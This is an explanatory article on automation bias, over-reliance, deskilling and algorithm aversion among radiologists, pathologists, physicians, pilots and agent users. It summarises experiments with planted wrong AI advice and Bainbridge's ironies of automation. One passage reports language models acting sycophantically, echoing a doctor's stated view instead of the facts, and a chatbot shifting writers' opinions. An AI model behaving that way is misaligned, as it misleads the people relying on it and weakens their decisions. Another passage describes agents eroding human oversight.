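# Over-reliance and Deskilling Among Operators Who Use AI Decision Support

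## What are over-reliance and deskilling?

Doctors, pilots, analysts and other trained people increasingly use AI systems to help them make decisions. Such a system is called decision support when it recommends, flags or ranks, and a person makes the final decision. That person is the operator, who is trained for the task and answers for the result. Over-reliance and deskilling are two ways this arrangement can go wrong. For example, a radiologist may open a chest X-ray that the software has labelled "Normal". In over-reliance, the radiologist accepts the label and misses a tumour that he or she would have found alone. In deskilling, years of reading X-rays with the software leave the radiologist less able to find tumours without it.

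Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested the X-ray case experimentally in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three they saw results that they believed came from AI products. One of the researchers had actually chosen these results and made them wrong for twelve patients, including four who had cancer but were labeled "Normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when working alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the false label, depending on how the researchers presented the result. This was a small pilot, and the analysis excluded one participant who saw through the cover story, so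 each percentage is based on five readers and four films, or about twenty readings. The unaided session also always came first. Still, misses rose in all three sessions with supposed AI results. When the labels were correct, the same readers did better with them than without.

Detection is measured by two rates. The hit rate is the share of real problems that a person or system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases flagged by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a radiologist who sent every patient for a CT scan would have a perfect hit rate. The readers in the pilot leaned that way. For eight healthy patients whose films later carried a false "Abnormal" label, they asked for a scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it. For AI systems that read chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues quote a hit rate of 87%, which means that 13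 of every 100 patients with an abnormality are passed as normal, and a false-alarm rate of 11%.

### The terms, applied to one X-ray

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This definition of over-reliance is easy to score but too broad. It includes a radiologist who accepts a wrong label but would have missed the tumour anyway. Over-reliance is better defined as accepting a system's output when the person would have decided better without it. Showing over-reliance then requires measuring how well the person does the task without the AI.

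Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting an output when following it would have been better. It can be hard to identify because a bad outcome after a rejection does not by itself prove that the person should have followed the output. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, the report of a large randomised trial, describes patients who were diagnosed with cancer after a reader had dismissed the AI's finding on their X-ray. On review, the trial's team knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made an error.

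Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. A radiologist with a long queue, for example, may follow software without trusting it much.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it. For example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow, sees the label "Normal", and decides that the shadow is nothing. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. A complacent radiologist doesn't look closely enough to notice the shadow. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* identifies the end of a shift as another risky condition, and reports that automation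 bias is said to be strongest when the system labels a case normal.

The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the unmarked tumour. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might order a scan for a shadow the software outlined, even though an earlier film shows the same harmless scar.

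People miss things without computers too, so in *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether the aid causes the omissions. In a simplified flight task, 80 undergraduates followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them about events, but it did not prompt them about six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

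The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Across all 100 events, they still did better than students without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can therefore improve overall results while making people worse on the cases where it fails. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%.

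Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for cases where the AI flags nothing, and would keep "automation bias" for cases where it makes a recommendation. They argue that a hospital can require radiologists to record their own reading before they see what the software has flagged, but this rule doesn't apply when the software flags nothing. The hospital's records then show a human error with no trace of the AI. This argument is weaker if the hospital requires an independent reading of every film, which would cover these cases too but take more time. The proposal rests on theory and a thought experiment, while the older usage, in which automation bias produces errors of both omission and commission, is supported by measurements.

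Unlike the terms above, which describe what happens while the AI is running, deskilling and never-skilling describe what happens to the person over time. Berzin and Topol (2025) introduced the two terms together to medical readers in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. Berzin and Topol also describe "mis-skilling", in which a clinician adopts the AI's errors or biases.

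A deskilled radiologist and a never-skilled one may miss the same tumours when the software is switched off, and only an earlier record of unaided performance can distinguish them. Never-skilling can affect experienced clinicians as well as trainees. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven across a clinician's practice, and that a very experienced doctor may have only a weak grasp of a particular condition.

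### Three radiologists who miss the same tumour

Suppose three radiologists each report the same film as normal, although it shows a small tumour. The first has lost track of the situation. She is covering for a colleague, the software has sorted the queue, and she has not seen that last year's film was clear where there is now a shadow. The second has all this information and would find the tumour on an unlabelled film, but defers to the software's label. The third examines the film carefully but no longer recognises a small tumour partly hidden behind a rib.

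The hospital's statistics record these as three identical misses. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes them because they are different problems with different remedies. The first radiologist needs the old film and enough time to compare it with the new one. More practice in reading films does little for the second, who already reads well. The third would still make his mistake if he were asked to commit to a reading before the label appeared.

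Switching the AI off is a partial test, because the second radiologist's hit rate should recover and the third's should not. The first radiologist's problem is harder to catch, partly because people judge their own grasp of a situation badly, and an instruction to slow down when unsure will not help someone who feels sure. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness (their perception and understanding of what is going on around them) correlated very poorly with objective measures.

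The three conditions can also reinforce each other. A radiologist whose skill has faded is less able to check the label against their own judgment, and so has more reason to defer to it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The standard explanation of how capable operators end up in this position comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Their two remaining jobs are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

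Taking over from an automated system requires manual control skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control like a novice, and then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own handling. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

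Taking over an automated plant also requires knowledge. People easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience. The operator must also know what the plant is doing at the time of the takeover. In manually run plants, operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over an automated plant has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

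Bainbridge considered it close to impossible for operators to monitor an automated plant effectively. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay useful attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but operators can write down numbers without taking them in. A further difficulty, which applies fully to AI, is that operators are supposed to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the plant has a computer because it makes these decisions better than they do.

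Bainbridge drew two conclusions that later writers keep returning to. Former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day, so these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Decades later, this problem came to be called never-skilling. She also suggested that the most successful systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators of such systems get none of the practice that comes from dealing with frequent alarms.

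*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument but no experiment of its own, and some parts apply to the radiologist better than others. The points about handling the controls matter less, because reading an X-ray does not involve keeping a process steady at a target value. The radiologist also still gets some practice by deciding on every film, which an operator behind an automatic controller does not do. How much practice depends on what the radiologist does before agreeing with the software. Bainbridge also considered this case, writing that an operator who follows a computer's advice is "getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". Whether skill declines under such conditions has to be measured, and the closest evidence so far is a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unaided detection fell after AI came into routine use.

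### From control rooms to AI agents

Aviation supplied much of the early evidence. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Researchers call this being "out of the loop", and investigators have also found it behind failures in power grids and oil drilling. Endsley concludes, much as Bainbridge did, that the more automation a system has and the more reliable its automation, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over in time.

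Machine learning made checking harder, because a system that has learned from examples has no list of rules for the operator to consult, and its behaviour can change as it learns from new data. Still, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing a classifier had only one output to judge, such as a prediction or a risk score. A language model produces long texts or code that may have no single correct answer to compare them with, and it can present invented content as fact. An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, often faster than anyone can review them. Its user approves one request after another and gradually stops reading them. Even experienced software developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They approve actions more than they make decisions,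 so "decision support" only loosely describes what the agents provide.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that Bainbridge's irony now applies to agents, and that long use wears down the abilities that oversight needs. For agents, their position paper relies on interviews and self-reports from developers, which can show that people feel distant from the work but not how much skill they have lost. The evidence on language models has a similar gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

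## Why do operators defer to automated recommendations?

An operator can follow a wrong recommendation for several reasons. A busy radiologist may not look closely at the film. Another may notice a shadow but give more weight to the software's "Normal" label. A third may suspect a tumour but expect less trouble for agreeing with the software than for overruling it. Psychologists first studied these reasons in aviation, and most current explanations go back to early experiments that used simple flight simulations without machine learning.

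### Attention moves to other tasks

People doing several tasks at once tend to neglect the one a machine handles. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this neglect harms performance. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

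After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. High reliability seems to be only part of the cause, because some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable. People may have less reason to recheck a routine whose reliability never changes.

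*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives a general explanation of such findings based on attention. Manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention and usually win. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper about advice from language models, the review explains both complacency and automation bias this way. The 2026 paper adds that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when their mental load is high. For example, a radiologist may be taking calls from a ward while reading films. Because callers would notice at once if she stopped listening, she may look at an unmarked film for five seconds rather than thirty, which nobody would notice. She may then miss an unmarked tumour, or order a scan for a marked scar without opening last year's film.

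In 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic demonstration of both omission and commission errors, a flight experiment with 80 students. Of the students with the automated aid, 23.1% followed all six of its wrong instructions. A trade-press article, Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), treated the result as a warning about cockpit design, although the participants were undergraduates and the task was much simpler than flying.

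One detail of the experiment fits the attentional account less well. If the aid freed attention, the students who had it should have been better at following the moving target with the joystick, which was their most demanding task. But they tracked the target no better than students without the aid, and they found the session just as difficult. Either the aid freed little attention or the students didn't use it.

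A follow-up with 144 students suggests that the two errors have partly different causes. The students worked alone or in pairs, and half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Neither having a partner nor seeing the prompt made a difference. Students who learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but this training had no effect on omissions. A plausible reason is that the warning led students to doubt instructions when they appeared, but nothing prompted them to check when the aid failed to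 announce an event.

### Checking takes effort and rarely finds an error

Competing tasks cannot fully explain automation bias, because it also occurs in people who have only one task. The research that found this, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), suggested that the difficulty of verifying an output may itself be a cause.

Operators usually gain little by checking an automated recommendation. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 chest X-rays show a tumour, and that the software has a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, the figures Bernstein and colleagues quote for such systems. The software then leaves 8,824 films unmarked, of which 13, or about one in 680, show a tumour. If a radiologist spends two extra minutes on every unmarked film and catches 80% of these tumours, each tumour found takes about 28 hours of work.

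A check is worth making when q × d × L is greater than c, where q is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the check reveals the error, L is the harm this prevents and c is the time and effort the check takes. Better software lowers q, so checking its outputs less can be sensible. This becomes a problem when the operator spends the time and effort but the harm falls on somebody else, such as a patient, because the operator may then check less than the patient would want.

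*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of effort in a randomised experiment. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors. Some workers only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one.

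The extra effort of entering a correction made workers less willing to object to a figure, whether or not they had good reason to. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for the other workers). There was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally, but in a hospital the same reluctance could do real harm, because missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

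Many workers in this experiment probably accepted wrong figures because they could not tell that the figures were wrong. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Laziness does not explain most of the mistakes. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. Because every worker saw the supposed AI suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many would have found the right figure alone, which is the test for over-reliance.

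### The first suggestion anchors judgement

An operator who does check the system's answer may still anchor on it. Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, even when it is irrelevant.

Researchers can measure the pull of a suggestion when the answer is a number. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

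weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means the pathologist adopted its estimate. The value is negative if the pathologist moves away from the advice, and it is undefined if the initial estimate and the advice are the same.

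Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI estimates. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

Giving advice considerable weight can be rational. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI gave it 0.54. Anchoring leads to over-reliance when operators still give high weight to advice they know enough to recognise as wrong.

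### The system seems to be the better judge

Operators may also defer because they think the system knows more than they do. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes this as epistemic authority, meaning that users have reason to think an output is correct because the system learned from so much data. Users may then feel compelled to follow the output, and may even reverse a correct decision of their own. Philosophers distinguish this overtrust from a mental shortcut, in which a person accepts the output instead of working through the evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss both accounts in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*.

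Believing in the system is often justified, because an operator with no other information should follow software that is right more often than they are. Skitka's students, however, had more accurate gauges to consult and underestimated the aid on average, so blind faith alone does not explain their behavior. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate did follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), while those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka's text describes this second relationship the other way round, but the correlations in the paper's table support the reading here.

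The annotation experiment showed a similar pattern. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in an apparently unrelated survey. The more sceptical half caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The relationship held after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But they did not try to change workers' attitudes, so the sceptics may have been more accurate for some other reason. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were also wrong, so scepticism may help less with a more accurate system.

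### Responsibility and blame

Students in Skitka's experiment who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, the strongest in the experiment) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). The questionnaire measured a feeling of shared responsibility, which is not quite the same as fear of blame. Students filled it in after the task, so some may have used it to explain mistakes they had already noticed.

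At work, operators may also defer to avoid blame. If a radiologist accepts the software's label "Normal" and misses a tumour, she can point out that approved software gave the same result. If she overrules the software and is wrong, the hospital's records show that she rejected a correct warning. She may expect to be held responsible only for the second error, even if both harm the patient equally. This incentive depends on the employer and the law. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the size and persistence of automation bias.

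Concern about other people's opinion can also make people defer less. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a treatment that made participants care about how others would see them reduced the share of AI recommendations they followed by 4.5 percentage points. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, while the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Their performance fell by 2.7 percentage points, which equals the expected loss of 4.5 × (0.85 − 0.25). Social pressure can increase or reduce reliance, depending on whether a workplace sees relying on a machine as incompetence or as following procedure.

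### Fluent and sycophantic advice

Older decision support usually gave a label, a mark or a number. A language model can also give reasons, and researchers suspect that this encourages deference. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that surgeons put less effort into finding another interpretation when a recommendation is fluent and coherent. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, a fluent explanation may make advice more credible even when the reasoning is weak. Both ideas extend older mechanisms, since good prose makes checking seem less necessary and a complete argument is a stronger anchor than a single word.

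Direct evidence that a language model's fluency leads people to defer to it is harder to find. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. The study shows that a language model can mislead doctors, but not that its fluency was the cause. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in two forms, as a bare label and as a polished explanation.

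Language models can also be sycophantic, giving answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems often do this and warn that it can impair people's decisions. Sycophancy makes a model's second opinion less valuable. A doctor who writes "I think this is a harmless scar" and receives agreement may become more confident, although the model may only have repeated the doctor's view. The doctor would not experience this as deferring to the machine. The model can also influence the user. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the text and the writers' own opinions.

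### How deference changes with use

Deference can develop within a single session, and in the 1993 experiments it did so after about 20 minutes. *Algorithmic Habituation* suggests that something similar happens over longer periods, as repeated good experiences gradually raise trust and reduce critical evaluation. This would explain why users of AI agents stop reading the requests they approve, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. However, the paper on habituation proposes a framework and does not follow a group of users over time.

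Researchers disagree about how much the first few encounters with a system matter. Bengio and colleagues conclude that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. But in Beck and colleagues' own experiment, making the first three figures all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how workers handled the next seven.

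To explain the conflict, Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. Three examples may also be too few. Some workers may not have recognised the early errors, and an error can lower trust only if somebody notices it. Designers of other experiments have assumed that early success matters. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were always correct so that the system would seem credible. But the study had no group that saw early mistakes, so it cannot show how much the early accuracy mattered.

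Beck and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became more averse to algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. *Human aversion?* (2025) describes the same study as showing that people penalise an algorithm for errors that they forgive in a human. Beck and colleagues also cite evidence that distrust can decrease with experience. Trust may therefore grow slowly over many uneventful cases and fall sharply after one obvious mistake. Neither change ensures that an operator's trust matches the system's error rate.

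### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to resist an algorithm even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement, which can lead to under-reliance. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both as dependent on context, so one person may show appreciation in one task and aversion in another.

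Rejecting correct advice can be a larger problem than following incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. In the West Point sample, the rate of following incorrect advice (automation bias) was 9.0%, and the rate of rejecting correct advice (algorithm aversion) was 45.1%. In the general public, the rates were 3.9% and 44.4%.

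These rates depend on how often the advice was correct, how difficult the task was and whether participants had formed their own view first, so they don't show that over-reliance is rare in general. Following advice is easier for someone who sees it first than for someone who must change an answer they have already committed to. How serious each error is also matters. In a job where the system is usually right and its mistakes are minor, rejecting its advice may do more harm than following it uncritically.

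General scepticism makes operators reject more recommendations, both bad and good. In the annotation experiment, sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. To avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance, operators need some way to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Conflicting results on time pressure and expertise

The attentional account predicts that time pressure increases deference, but experimental results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. In their own experiment, pathologists had limited time for half of the images and gave the AI's estimate more weight on those images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI estimates more often, but when they did so under pressure, their answers were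 further from the truth.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. A hurried operator has a reason to accept advice that takes one click to follow and a minute to check, but may find it quicker to ignore advice that requires opening another screen and interpreting it. Studies also measure different things. A study that counted only wrong decisions would have found no effect of time pressure on Rosbach's pathologists, while one that measured how far each estimate moved would have found a clear one.

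Experience usually reduces deference to wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates. They also cite a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis after a conflicting suggestion. In Dratsch's mammography study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but their accuracy still fell steeply.

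Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that people weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves. Experts have more confidence in themselves, often with better reason, but confidence can mislead. The pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreement with the system made them feel sure. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* adds that algorithm aversion is often stronger among domain experts. Experts may therefore resist wrong advice more partly because they resist all advice more, and only a test that includes both correct and incorrect recommendations can separate the two.

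## How often do trained operators follow wrong advice?

In recent experiments, doctors dropped a correct answer after wrong AI advice in roughly 2% to 7% of all decisions. These figures are small partly because in most decisions the AI is right or the doctor is already wrong. In one experiment that counted only decisions where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, doctors gave up the correct answer about a third of the time.

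### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system that made its own mistakes, whereas many experiments plant errors in the advice. About half of the system's results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in each sample, first without the AI and then with it. The researchers counted an estimate as a mistake if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the share a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. A pathologist who wrongly puts a sample above this threshold may send it for a test that misses a mutation.

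In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold, which matters for treatment, after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led the expert to fix a mistake. These changes therefore introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. The average distance from the true value still fell, from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

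Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found similar rates, between 6% and 11%. The 7% figure divides the 38 cases by all 560 estimates. The probability that an expert will follow wrong advice would instead be calculated from only the estimates where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Visual estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, so an expert who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

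### Physicians who use language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

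Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

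The averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, scores on them fell by about 28 points. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group that worked without AI. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis without AI therefore widens the gap as much as one who abandoned the right answer because of the AI's advice.

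In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. All of them received the same advice, but half also saw ratings of how accurate it was likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the loss from wrong advice is avoidable.

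In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each physician's answer before showing the AI's advice, so that correct answers the AI overturned could be separated from errors the physician would have made anyway. The 46 participants, who worked in dermatology and came from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of an AI assistant called CORA, along with passages from the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Based on the study's counts, all 736 decisions break down as follows.

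| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

Physicians gave 128 wrong final answers. In only 17 of these cases, the physician started with the correct answer and gave it up when the AI was wrong. In 105 cases, the physician's initial answer was already wrong, including 61 in which the physician rejected correct advice (under-reliance). Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance mainly because the AI was usually right. The rates of the two mistakes were similar. Physicians rejected 36% of correct advice when their initial answer was wrong (61 of 171) and followed 35% of wrong advice when their initial answer was right (17 of 48).

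The physicians also judged whether the cited passages supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations, which are meant to help people check an AI, may have made its mistakes more convincing. The numbers are small. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already believed the answer may have judged its sources more generously.

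*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when the system showed visual explanations.

### Soldiers and consultants

One of the largest experiments outside medicine tested military decisions, but its participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. Participants answered, received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. They changed it after 23% of recommendations. This figure includes changes made after correct advice and after advice attributed to a human analyst, so it is not a rate of over-reliance.

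The estimated probability that people would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may make people more confident in AI before they learn where it fails.

*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same task to compare 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the contrast. Another possible reason is that the cadets had less need of advice, since they identified 77% of aircraft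 correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets are not yet experienced officers.

Wrong advice also affects business professionals. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment on 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI assistance lowered the consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

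### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

More experienced operators seem to rely less on AI, but wrong advice can still mislead them. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Dratsch's 2023 mammography experiment included beginners as well as experts, and wrong suggestions misled the experts too.

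Experts may also benefit less when the advice is right. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than less experienced ones, although results differed between studies.

Novices and experts can have the same final accuracy even when wrong advice affects them very differently. Suppose a novice and an expert each read 100 X-rays that the software labels incorrectly. Alone, the novice would have read 60 correctly and the expert 90. If both read 50 correctly with the software, it led to 10 fewer correct readings for the novice and 40 fewer for the expert. The novice's other 40 mistakes come from a lack of skill, so resisting the software's advice better would not fix them.

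### The case for deferring

Following wrong advice is not always evidence of poor judgement. An operator who is less accurate than the AI and can't tell when it is wrong will follow some bad advice, but would make more mistakes by overriding the AI.

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this argument to medicine in a *JAMA* essay in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They think autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030, but acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, not real patients. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod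 Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

The dermatology experiment supports their argument. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. A person with the final say improves on the AI only if

correct answers kept when the AI is wrong > correct AI answers rejected.

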